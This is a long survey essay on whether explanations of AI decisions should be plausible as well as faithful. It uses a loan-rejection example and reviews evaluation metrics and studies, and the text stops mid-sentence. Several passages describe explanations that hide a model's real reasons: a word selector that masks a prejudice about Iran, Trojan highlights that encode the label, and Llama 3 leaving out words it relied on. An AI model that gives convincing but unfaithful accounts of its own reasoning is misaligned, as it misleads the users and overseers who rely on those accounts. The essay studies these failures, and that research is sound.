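# Should explanations of AI decisions be plausible as well as faithful?

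## Faithfulness and plausibility defined

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the area of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of calculations that can involve millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it made a particular decision. Hospitals, lenders and courts are still interested in such systems, so researchers have built methods that supply an explanation along with the decision, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a few highlighted words in a letter, a short list of factors, or a sentence or two of prose.

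Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which researchers measure by collecting ratings or by checking how far it overlaps with explanations that people gave. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) cite Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) for the distinction, though Herman used the term "persuasiveness" instead of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to Harrington and colleagues (1985).

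Researchers have never settled on names for these two properties. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of several hundred papers, call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, another large review, call faithfulness "fidelity". This can cause confusion, because Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" when a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original. That is a weaker property, since the two models can reach the same outputs in different ways.

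### One rejection, four explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that adds up points. The model has several hundred inputs, because every postcode district has its own coefficient, and the cutoff is 600. One applicant scores 571 and is rejected. Compared with an average applicant, she lost 48 points for her postcode and 3 for her slightly low income. With an average postcode she would have scored 619 and got the loan, but with an average income she would have scored only 574. So the model rejected her mainly because of where she lives.

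A loan officer has to deal with her case, and he receives one of four explanations.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Does it convince the loan officer? | Can he follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low income" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Postcode" | Yes | No, he thinks it a bad reason to refuse a loan | Yes |
| A printout of every coefficient | Yes | No, he can't make anything of it | No |
| A random list of inputs | No | No | Yes, for what it's worth |

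"Low income" is the awkward case, because the officer has no cause to doubt it even though the model's decision was not based on it. Her income is a bit low, and low income is a respectable reason to refuse credit.

"Postcode" is faithful but not exhaustive, since it leaves out the 3 points for income and everything else in her file. Nauta and colleagues therefore separate correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). The printout is both correct and complete, but it contains several hundred numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so always loses some of it, and they prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. On that view "postcode" is a very good short explanation of this rejection, and "postcode, and to a small extent income" is slightly better.

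A bank can end up giving "low income" as the reason for a decision its model based on postcodes, even if nobody intends to mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a second component, trained on explanations written by people, writes a textual explanation of the model's decision. If the bank trains such a component on its old rejection letters, the component will tend to produce "low income" because that is what loan officers used to write. Its training does not reward it for matching what the scoring model did.

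People can also introduce the error themselves. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, split an explanation into evidence, which is an objective quantity taken from the model, and an interpretation, which is what someone takes that quantity to show. The evidence can be accurate while the interpretation is wrong. They suspect that people often interpret a model as they interpret each other, by attributing beliefs and intentions, which produces accounts that sound right whether or not they describe the calculation. A correct output rarely shows which interpretation is right. A classifier that tells zebras from salmon may have learned stripes and gills, or savannas and rivers, and either would give the right answers on ordinary photographs.

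### What "plausible" means

Faithfulness has one core meaning and many proposed tests. Plausibility has at least four meanings, and authors slide between them.

The most common definition of plausible is "convincing", which could mean that the explanation convinces a reader that the model worked as described or that its decision was right. A later definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, which Rizzo and colleagues quote, takes the second meaning. It requires an explanation to be convincing "towards the model prediction", regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. "Postcode" does badly by this standard because it makes the rejection look worse. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which offers a scoring guide for explanations, also cites a milder definition from Agarwal and colleagues (2024), "seemingly logical and coherent to human users". It notes that rewarding explanations for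 being convincing in Jacovi and Goldberg's stronger sense might encourage deception.

Plausibility can also be measured as agreement with a human rationale, which is the set of words, image regions or reasons that a person marked as justifying the correct answer. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, treat this as the narrow, computable version of plausibility and people's direct judgment as the broad one. Loan officers asked which fields on an application form justify a refusal would probably mark income, existing debts and missed payments. An explanation that cites low income would match that rationale, while one that cites postcode would not. The officers can mark the fields without having seen the bank's model.

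Some authors use "plausibility" to mean acceptability to the user. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) defines it as whether an explanation is meaningful to the user, and so supports comprehension and uptake. The paper adds that an explanation can be meaningful without being faithful to the model, factually true, or valid within the domain. For the rejected applicant, "low income" is meaningful, true of her, and a valid consideration in lending, but it is not faithful to the model.

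Rizzo and colleagues at one point define plausibility differently, as fit with the user's understanding of how the model decides. This definition can reverse judgments about which explanations are plausible. A loan officer who has spent a year watching the model turn down people from the same three estates will find "postcode" plausible and doubt "low income", even though he thinks postcode is a bad reason to refuse anyone. The plausibility column in the table therefore holds only for a particular reader and a particular definition. If one researcher reports that an explanation is plausible and another reports that it isn't, they may not disagree, because they may be using different definitions or considering different readers.

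The broad sense of plausibility, being convincing to people, matters most in deciding whether explanations should be plausible. Overlap with human rationales mostly serves as an easier-to-measure substitute.

### Understandability, usefulness and correct decisions

An explanation is understandable if a reader can follow what it conveys about the model, whether or not the reader finds the model's reasons good. The printout does not meet this standard, but "postcode" is easy to understand, and the officer objects to it because he understands it.

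*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as a prerequisite for usefulness, arguing that people need plausibility to make sense of anything. Jin, Li and Hamarneh offer a counterexample in which a classifier has to tell bees from flies, and the heat map highlights a flower in the background. The map is baffling by itself. If a text label states that the highlighted feature is the flower, the reader sees at once how the model reached "bee", though no person would give the flower as a reason for calling something a bee.

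The counterexample seems to work, at least if "plausible" means matching human reasons. If it only means "not gibberish", the hierarchy is easier to defend, but then "postcode" also counts as plausible and the word rules out little. The hierarchy is still partly right, because a bare heat map on the bee's wings is easier to read than one on a patch of background. Viewers can fill in the missing steps from what they already know about bees.

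An explanation's usefulness depends on who is asking. The applicant can do little with "postcode" except move house, but it is a very strong lead for an auditor checking the bank for discrimination. Nauta and colleagues describe evaluation methods that measure how hard an explanation is to act on by assigning a difficulty to each feature a person would have to change. The difficulty can be infinite, as it is for becoming younger. None of these measurements depends on whether the explanation convinces its reader. If the explanation were "low income", the applicant might find a better-paid job and reapply, only to gain a few points and be rejected again.

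Faithfulness and plausibility are both separate from whether the decision was right. Faithfulness is accuracy about the model, so a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look bad, and often will. Nauta and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow scores badly when compared with a human's outline of the animal, but it correctly describes how a bad classifier works. The same is true of "postcode".

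Jin, Li and Hamarneh call the converse case, a plausible explanation attached to a wrong decision, a misleading explanation. The label applies whether or not the explanation is faithful, although in ordinary speech "misleading" suggests that somebody has told a falsehood. Suppose a different bank's model does base its decisions on income, and it rejects a modestly paid nurse who would have repaid the loan. "Low income" is then a faithful and convincing explanation, but it still leads the loan officer to accept a wrong decision.

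### How researchers score the two properties

The direct way to score plausibility is to ask people. In the user studies that Nauta and colleagues collected, participants rate explanations for qualities such as reasonableness, relevance, sufficiency and trust, or they compare explanations from several methods and choose the best one. Sometimes a human produced one of the explanations being compared.

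Ratings measure plausibility in the broad sense, but a single number may mix several things. A participant who gives "low income" five out of five might mean that it is clear, that it is a good reason, or that the model probably worked that way. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite studies in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with their cultural background.

Collecting ratings is expensive and slow, so researchers more often measure overlap with a human rationale. For example, suppose a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative gives this one a negative label: "A dull, lifeless plot and painfully wooden acting sink this expensive sequel." A person marks six words that justify the label: dull, lifeless, painfully, wooden, acting, sink. The explanation method highlights five: dull, lifeless, wooden, sink, expensive. The two sets share four words.

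The usual score is intersection over union, the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either set. With H for the human's words and E for the explanation's,

IoU = |H ∩ E| / |H ∪ E| = 4 / (6 + 5 − 4) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

The score ranges from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (a perfect match). Both the missing words (painfully, acting) and the added one (expensive) lower it. Other measures also compare the explanation with a reference. For image heat maps, researchers may check whether the hottest point falls inside a region that a person outlined. When an explanation gives every feature a numerical weight, they compute the correlation with human weights, and when it is prose, they count the phrases it shares with a reference text.

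The 0.57 depends on who did the marking. An annotator who marked only "dull" and "wooden" would have given the same explanation 2/5, or 0.40. The formula also includes nothing about the model. If the model had learned that sequels get bad reviews and reacted to "sequel" alone, the explanation would still score 0.57, while a faithful explanation highlighting "sequel" would score zero. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes this whole family of measures for comparing explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model, which gives an unfair score to a faithful explanation of an unexpected mechanism.

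To test faithfulness, researchers delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model's output changes. If it doesn't, those words probably weren't driving the decision. The test is indirect because there is no record of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. Nauta and colleagues also report a concern that a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

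Comparing a model's explanation with the one people expect can measure both plausibility and faithfulness if the dataset is built for it. Researchers sometimes create artificial data in which only one feature separates the classes, such as pictures of flowers that differ only in colour. A model that classifies nearly all of them correctly has almost certainly learned the colour, so agreement with the expected explanation is decent evidence of faithfulness. With film reviews or loan files, a model may be accurate without using the features people expect, so the same score isn't good evidence of faithfulness.

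### How common the criterion is

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Some 58% of these contained a quantitative evaluation. Jin, Li and Hamarneh report that 68 of those 181 papers (37.6%) used plausibility, which made it the most popular of the review's twelve criteria. Seventy-three papers measured only one criterion, and according to Nauta and colleagues it was often plausibility.

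The count of 68 papers probably understates plausibility's influence. Another 33% of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable to the researchers. That is also a judgment of plausibility, but it is unquantified and made by the people with the most to gain from it. Across the two groups, a little over half of the new methods were judged at least partly on whether their explanations looked right.

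Limited evidence suggests that practitioners behave similarly. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite a study in which eight of 25 machine-learning practitioners (32%) chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

These figures stop at 2020, before large numbers of people began to get explanations from chatbots. The later review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorted evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and found 18 aimed directly at faithfulness and 12 at plausibility. The review counts kinds of measure, not how often each is used, so these numbers don't show that the field has changed its priorities. The group with the most publications (119) is comparison with annotated or synthetic "ground truth" data, and the reviewers file it under both properties.

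### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about plausibility are often arguing about different claims.

The claim that a plausible explanation is probably faithful is empirical, and it would be reasonable if models mostly decided as people do. A loan officer can't check this from the explanation alone. If he sees "low income", either the model relied on income and the explanation method reported it correctly, or the model relied on postcode and the method misreported it, so that two faults produced a plausible explanation. If he sees "postcode", either the model did rely on postcode, which is objectionable, or it relied on income and the method was wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues describe these four combinations for heat maps, and a reader who has only the heat map can't tell which one applies. To decide how much weight a plausible explanation deserves, the officer would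 first need to know how often the model reasons like a person, which is roughly what he wanted to learn from the explanation.

Another claim is that plausibility is a goal in its own right, whether or not it reveals anything about the model. Deletion tests can't refute this claim because it is about what explanations are for, and someone can hold it while giving up the claim that plausibility is evidence about the model. Rizzo and colleagues take something like this position when they call plausibility important but not indispensable, and faithfulness the property that methods need to have. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to evaluate faithfulness without any influence from plausibility, but they describe the two as useful for different purposes. Accepting plausibility as a goal doesn't settle what to do when it conflicts with faithfulness, as it does when the loan officer can have either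 the true reason or an agreeable one, but not both.

The strongest claim is that pursuing plausibility does harm. Jin, Li and Hamarneh defend this claim, which applies when developers select or tune their methods to be convincing, not when an explanation merely happens to be convincing. The usual reply is that plausibility is fine so long as the explanation is also faithful. This doesn't answer their argument, because they already assume a satisfactory level of faithfulness. They argue that the harm comes from convincing explanations of wrong decisions, such as the decision to deny the nurse a loan. Whether this harm is real depends on how people behave when they read such explanations and on how often the model is wrong.

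## The argument for judging explanations on faithfulness alone

One case against plausibility doesn't depend on whether convincing explanations do any harm. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue from what readers are in a position to know. Laid out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation of a decision is a claim about how the model reached it.
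2. Readers cannot observe how the model reached it.
3. When readers approve of an explanation, they are therefore going by how well it fits what they already believe.
4. **Thus:** readers' approval cannot show that the claim is true.

A loan officer who accepts "low income" as the explanation for an AI's refusal can compare it only with his own idea of a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

Jacovi and Goldberg defend the claim about what readers can observe by saying that if people understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. This is slightly too simple, since people can partly understand a model. An officer who has seen a year of its decisions has some grounds to doubt "low income" as the reason for a rejection. But his doubt is based on past rejections, and a researcher could test the explanation against those directly, without asking the officer's opinion of it.

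Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge will probably ignore an unfaithful explanation if it is absurd, but may act on it if it is plausible, with legal consequences for the defendant. They suggest that this may be the worst case of all. They add that expertise does little to prevent it, citing work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much.

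### Testing without approval

Their guidelines for testing faithfulness follow from this. Researchers should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human labels. Labels are unsuitable because they record what a person thinks the model should have done, while a method should explain wrong decisions as well as right ones. Models described as interpretable by design need the same tests. Researchers once claimed that attention, the weights that some networks assign to each word of a text, was interpretable by design, but later work cast doubt on this.

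An experiment in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows that checking explanations against human labels can give very misleading results. The researchers used a linear model that recognizes handwritten digits and is simple enough for its weights to serve as a faithful explanation. They drew a box around each digit and checked whether the pixel that contributed most to the score fell inside the box. Then they changed the weights on the top-left corner pixel, which raised the score of every digit by the same amount. The explanation was still faithful and the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of images that passed the check fell from 100% to 0%.

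The guidelines rule out judging an explanation by whether people approve of it, but they don't rule out tests that involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg mention, without objecting, a test in which people see an input and its explanation and then guess the model's decision. Someone could correctly guess the rejection from the explanation "postcode" and still find it disgraceful.

Most of the remaining tests examine the model directly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that they rely on unproven assumptions. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions reason alike, so a faithful method must explain them alike. The zebra classifiers challenge this assumption, at least on ordinary photographs, because they make the same predictions but one relies on stripes and the other on savannas. Other researchers assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations.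 Deletion tests rely on the assumption that each part of an input contributes independently, but in a review that says "not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

Researchers mostly use these tests to show that a method is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect them to keep succeeding because they regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn", so they think we learn little from another counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a method might be much more faithful on film reviews than on question answering, or for one group of loan applicants than for another.

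Jacovi and Goldberg left others to define this graded measure of faithfulness. Four years later, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) still wrote in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that faithfulness had no formal definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness is well defined for causal explanations of a network's internals. But Jacovi and Goldberg want to know when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice, and a definition wouldn't settle that because it depends on what someone is using the method for.

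### A useful explanation that describes nothing

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that produces heat maps over text, highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People could use these heat maps to tell when to trust the model, even though the highlights don't show how it reached its decision.

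Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Each label comes with a heat map that highlights sensible words when the label is right and commas when it is wrong. A user who reverses the label whenever commas are highlighted will get all 100 right, compared with 80 for a user who always follows the model. Yet every heat map is false, because the highlighted words and commas had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

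No real system could identify which of its model's answers are wrong. But explanations will help users a little if they look even slightly better, on average, when the model is right. A method whose highlights happen to be tidier when the model is confident would probably have this effect.

The comma system also shows the limits of this argument. Its users did better, and Jacovi and Goldberg call it useful. They also accept that measuring usefulness matters for some purposes. A company that sells decision aids could agree with every premise above and still want to build something like it.

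So the premises support the narrow conclusion that developers shouldn't measure faithfulness by people's approval or their success at a task. That conclusion seems very hard to reject, but the premises don't support the broader one that developers shouldn't aim at plausibility at all. A taste test can't measure how nutritious a meal is, but a cook may still want the food to taste good. The broader conclusion requires a further premise, either that readers don't need to be convinced or that convincing them works against their interests.

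### Plausibility as the explainer's goal

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, supply that premise. They draw on Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other, which lists several purposes: learning, checking that someone else has understood, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. They argue that persuasion is a goal of the person giving the explanation. The person who asked for it wants to understand how the decision came about, not to be talked into accepting it, even if it is correct. A developer who builds a system to be convincing is therefore pursuing a goal that its users don't share.

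Faithfulness and plausibility conflict most when the model is wrong. If the explanation exposes the bad reasoning, the model has only made a mistake. If the developer has trained the system to be persuasive, the explanation also gives the reader convincing reasons to accept the mistake, which Jacovi and Goldberg compare to lying. A classifier has no intentions, so it can't literally lie, but one of their examples shows how training can produce something similar.

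The example uses a common design in which one component, the selector, picks words from a text, and another, the predictor, makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually count such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably used nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But its developers also trained it to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country as a reason to call a review negative. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The user sees what looks like a forgivable error about one word and doesn't learn that the prediction came from a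 prejudice about Iran.

Developers can drift into this without deciding to. Herman (2017) describes how in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, a position paper that Jacovi and Goldberg list as withdrawn. Users prefer explanations that match their expectations, even mistaken ones, so user studies will sometimes reward explanations that agree with a user's mistake. Researchers publish and copy the methods that score best, so over time the field selects for whatever pleases users, even though each researcher only meant to measure quality. If that is right, the narrow and broad conclusions aren't as separate as they look, because a measure that everyone competes on becomes an aim. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues have a related worry that research on fitting explanations to their users is an ideal setting for producing deceptive ones.

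The premise about what readers want isn't true of every reader. A rejected applicant may care less about how the model works than about whether the bank can defend its refusal. Even so, she is better off with the real reason, because she can then judge whether it is a good one. She can't do that if the explanation cites her low income when the model relied on her postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that once users understand the steps the model took, they can decide whether those steps are plausible.

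The argument also depends heavily on what counts as persuasion. Herman includes simplification, so cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 makes it more persuasive and less descriptive. Banning persuasion in that sense would rule out nearly every explanation that a person could read. Herman doesn't want such a ban, and proposes building the most accurate explanation first, then adapting it to people in a separate step, where researchers can see what is lost. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term more narrowly, for explanations that convince people that the prediction is right. The broad conclusion is defensible only in that narrower sense. Jin, Li and Hamarneh later developed it into a full case for dropping the plausibility criterion.

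### What a faithful explanation should leave out

Even if the bank accepts all of this and gives its applicants only faithful explanations, it still has to choose among them. "Your score was 571 and the cutoff is 600" is an accurate account of the model's decision, and so is the printout of every coefficient, but neither would help the applicant much. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) treats this as a trade-off between completeness and a description people can understand, and recommends judging a method along the whole curve between the two. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but the bank would still have to decide how much completeness to give up to make its explanations understandable.

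Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, draws on the natural sciences, where deliberate falsehoods, or idealizations, are routine. Sullivan adopts the view that an explanation may omit or distort only what made no difference to the result. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution used a more harmful idealization. To save computation, it treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 km but deposits from farms as spreading much further, and so attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

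One of her tests for this is to remove the features that an explanation leaves out and check whether the decision stays the same. For the rejected applicant, we can assume that the rest of her file is average and that removing a feature means replacing its value with the average. The explanation "postcode" leaves out the applicant's income. With an average income she would still fall short of the cutoff, so the explanation passes. "Low income" leaves out her postcode, but with an average postcode she would get the loan, so it fails. The printout passes trivially because it leaves nothing out, but the standard also requires an explanation to use no more features than necessary.

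In the experiment with the handwritten digits, the corner pixel contributed more than any other to each digit's score. But it raised all the scores equally, so it had no effect on which digit scored highest, and by Sullivan's standard a good explanation of the choice would omit it. The explanation that scored 0% was faithful to the scores but did not help explain the decision. The human label was still not evidence for or against that explanation.

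Which factors made a difference to a decision depends on what the reader is asking. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people usually want to know why the model chose one option rather than a particular alternative. In one of their tests, a model filed a news story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology when it belonged under business. Without the headline, the model classified the story correctly, but restoring any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to bring back the error. Pointing to those words would be a good reply to an editor who asked "why not business?", even though it leaves out nearly the whole article.

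So faithfulness alone doesn't determine what goes into an explanation, and someone has to find out what readers want to know. This is different from finding out what would convince them. When the applicant asks "why did you reject me?", her postcode is relevant whether or not she or the loan officer thinks it's a good reason.

### Trojan explanations

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations* gives a more difficult example for the view that explanations should be judged on faithfulness alone. Suppose the selector predicts the label and encodes it in the highlight's position, choosing words near the start of the text for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor uses only the position of the words, not their meaning. Because the predictor's only input is the highlight, the highlight counts as faithful by the usual standard, but a person reading the highlighted words would learn nothing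 about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

To see whether this could happen in practice, they took three published systems of this design and trained another network to guess each system's decisions from the pattern of highlighting, with the words removed. The guesses beat chance in all 14 combinations of system and dataset that they managed to test, though the smallest margin was negligible (33.45% against 33.33%). The guesses were right up to 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews, against 50% by chance, and up to 42% on news stories sorted into four topics, against 25%.

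Jacovi and Goldberg caution that although the pattern contains information about the decision, the predictor may not use it. Chance may also be too low a baseline, since the pattern can reveal innocuous features such as the length of the text. For the news stories, measures of punctuation, capital letters and length in the full text predicted 41% of decisions. The same measures taken from the highlighted words alone did better in every combination tested, though by less than seven percentage points.

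Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the selector and predictor together can make the explanation encode the prediction. In their work on handwritten digits, as Puli and colleagues describe it, some methods learned to select a single black background pixel, and that selection predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

Puli and colleagues offer a definition of the problem that doesn't mention readers. An explanation is "encoding" if the choice of what to show carries information about the label beyond what the displayed values carry. They illustrate it with three inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label y copies a nine times out of ten. When c is 0, it copies b nine times out of ten. The explanation shows a or b, whichever one mattered, and never shows c. If it shows that a is 1, then

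P(y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.70

P(y = 1 | a = 1, and the explanation chose a) = 0.90

The extra 0.20 comes from c, which the explanation doesn't show. A deletion test doesn't detect this, because deleting a when c is 1 leaves only inputs that carry no information about y, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues prove that two well-known tests of the kind researchers use in place of human approval fail in this way.

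They found the same pattern in Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They gave it short texts in which one adjective described the writer's day and another described a film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives alone or told the reader to swap them. They asked it to list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

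Puli and colleagues say that encoding explanations are not faithful to the process that produced them. On this view, a Trojan highlight is accurate about the predictor but inaccurate about the selector, so it is unfaithful to the whole system. That would preserve the position that faithfulness is enough, provided researchers test the whole system with something better than deletion. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives conditions that guarantee a selection of features leaks nothing, and shows that existing methods don't meet them.

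Jacovi and Goldberg draw a different conclusion from their own example. They argue that faithfulness, as researchers define it, is not enough, because an explanation must also work the way its readers assume. People who see highlighted words assume that those words mattered, and don't expect the highlight's position to signal the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "aligned" if it is accurate and also works as readers expect. To achieve this, they reverse the usual order. The predictor first decides from the full text, the selector then picks out words, and a final check confirms that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone.

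The check guarantees only that the highlighted words support the decision. In the review of the film about Iran, the predictor could now label the review "negative" because of "Iran", while the selector highlights "disappointed". The highlight passes if "disappointed" alone also gets a negative label. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlight contains everything the predictor relied on, but a reader would have to know that it might leave something out.

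Researchers can measure how readers understand an explanation. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that laypeople often misread heat maps over text. Irrelevant features such as a word's length affected how important they thought it was, even though the heat map displayed its importance directly. The researchers reduced this distortion by adjusting the displayed values to compensate, so a heat map that departs slightly from the original values can give readers a more accurate idea of them. The researchers had to ask people to discover this, but they asked what the heat map meant to them, not whether it convinced them.

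## The argument from communication, trust and usability

A developer can accept everything Jacovi and Goldberg say about measuring faithfulness and still try to build explanations that people find convincing. Defenders of plausibility give three reasons to do so: people have to be able to understand an explanation, they won't use a system whose reasons look absurd, and they need reasons they can apply to their task.

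### Getting through to the hearer

In his survey of how people explain things to each other, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Miller describes explaining as a social act, in which one person picks out a few causes to answer another person's question. He also collects evidence that people prefer explanations that are simple and fit their existing beliefs. An argument for plausibility based on those findings goes roughly like this:

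1. An explanation succeeds only if its hearer comes to understand something.
2. People understand a new claim by connecting it with what they already know.
3. An implausible explanation doesn't connect with what they already know.
4. **Thus:** an implausible explanation fails.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* relies on a short version of this argument when it makes plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility. Its example of an implausible explanation is that a model classifies a student as disengaged because she did well on a problem.

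The third premise is the weak one. A teacher would understand that explanation at once and object to it because she understood it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. They call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from their prior knowledge, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days is very easy to apply, but nobody would believe it. They treat comprehensibility as a prerequisite for plausibility, which reverses the order in *Towards a Unified Framework*. Their order seems right, since people have to know what an explanation means before they can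 find it absurd, as with the flower that led a classifier to answer "bee".

A questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework* also counts against the paper's own hierarchy. It tests explanations of a neural network that detects students who exploit learning software instead of learning from it. Participants see a grid of inputs labelled v01 to v24 and the patterns the network looks for. They predict whether the network will flag the student and pick the change that would reverse its answer. It is hard to see how "v07 at action 2" could be plausible or implausible, yet anyone who answers correctly has followed the explanation. The paper concedes that participants could do this without knowing what the model is for, so their understanding is thin, but it is still an understanding of how the model works.

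The argument is more convincing if it is about belief rather than comprehension. Suppose the loan officer thinks one refusal in 20 is mainly due to the applicant's postcode. He also knows the bank's explanation tool reports "postcode" for all of those refusals and, by mistake, for one in ten of the others. Out of 200 refusals, the tool will report "postcode" correctly for 10 and wrongly for 19. When he reads "postcode", he should give it only about a one in three chance (10/29) of being true. His doubt is reasonable, and it will lead him to dismiss the true explanation of our applicant's rejection.

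So a surprising explanation needs more support than an unsurprising one. The bank can support this one by running her file again with an average postcode and showing him that the score rises from 571 to 619. This should convince him that the explanation is true, though he may still think the refusal was disgraceful. Giving "low income" as the reason instead of "postcode" would also remove his doubt, but that explanation would be false.

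### Trust and the acceptance of rules

The argument from trust is more practical:

1. An accurate system does no good unless people use it.
2. People won't use a system if its reasons look absurd to them, even if it is accurate.
3. **Thus:** the developers of an accurate system should make its reasons look acceptable.

Some evidence for the second premise comes from medicine. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) ran a program that learns if-then rules from data on two problems, screening for dementia and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. They ran it with and without "monotonicity constraints", which stop the program from using a fact as evidence in the direction opposite to the expected one. For example, such a constraint would forbid a rule that counted a patient's failure to name today's date as a sign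 of good health.

The researchers then asked experts how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with the constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others. The study measured stated willingness rather than actual use with patients, but it supports the idea that doctors resist rules that contradict medical knowledge.

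Doctors may also resist rules for being too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Kononenko (1993) in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree for that reason. They preferred explanations from a different kind of model, which listed the weight of every attribute and whether it counted for or against the diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, have usually assumed that people prefer short rules.

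To test this assumption, Fürnkranz and colleagues generated 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. One of the rules they print labels a mushroom poisonous if it smells foul. Another labels it poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data, the second covers 2,192, and neither covers an edible one.

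The researchers collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people on a crowdsourcing site across five experiments. They chose topics that participants could follow but couldn't judge reliably, and told participants they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct. In the first experiment, participants said which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strong their preference was. The researchers measured how closely these preferences followed rule length using Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

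| Subject | Preference for longer rules (τ) | The same, after screening for the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Cities | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 (not significant) | Not reported |
| Films | −0.01 (not significant) | Not reported |

Participants preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and did not prefer shorter ones in any subject. The last column comes from a second experiment. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some people misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, so a reader might think that each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule stricter. When they added questions on this point to the entry quiz, the failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for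 longer rules about cities disappeared.

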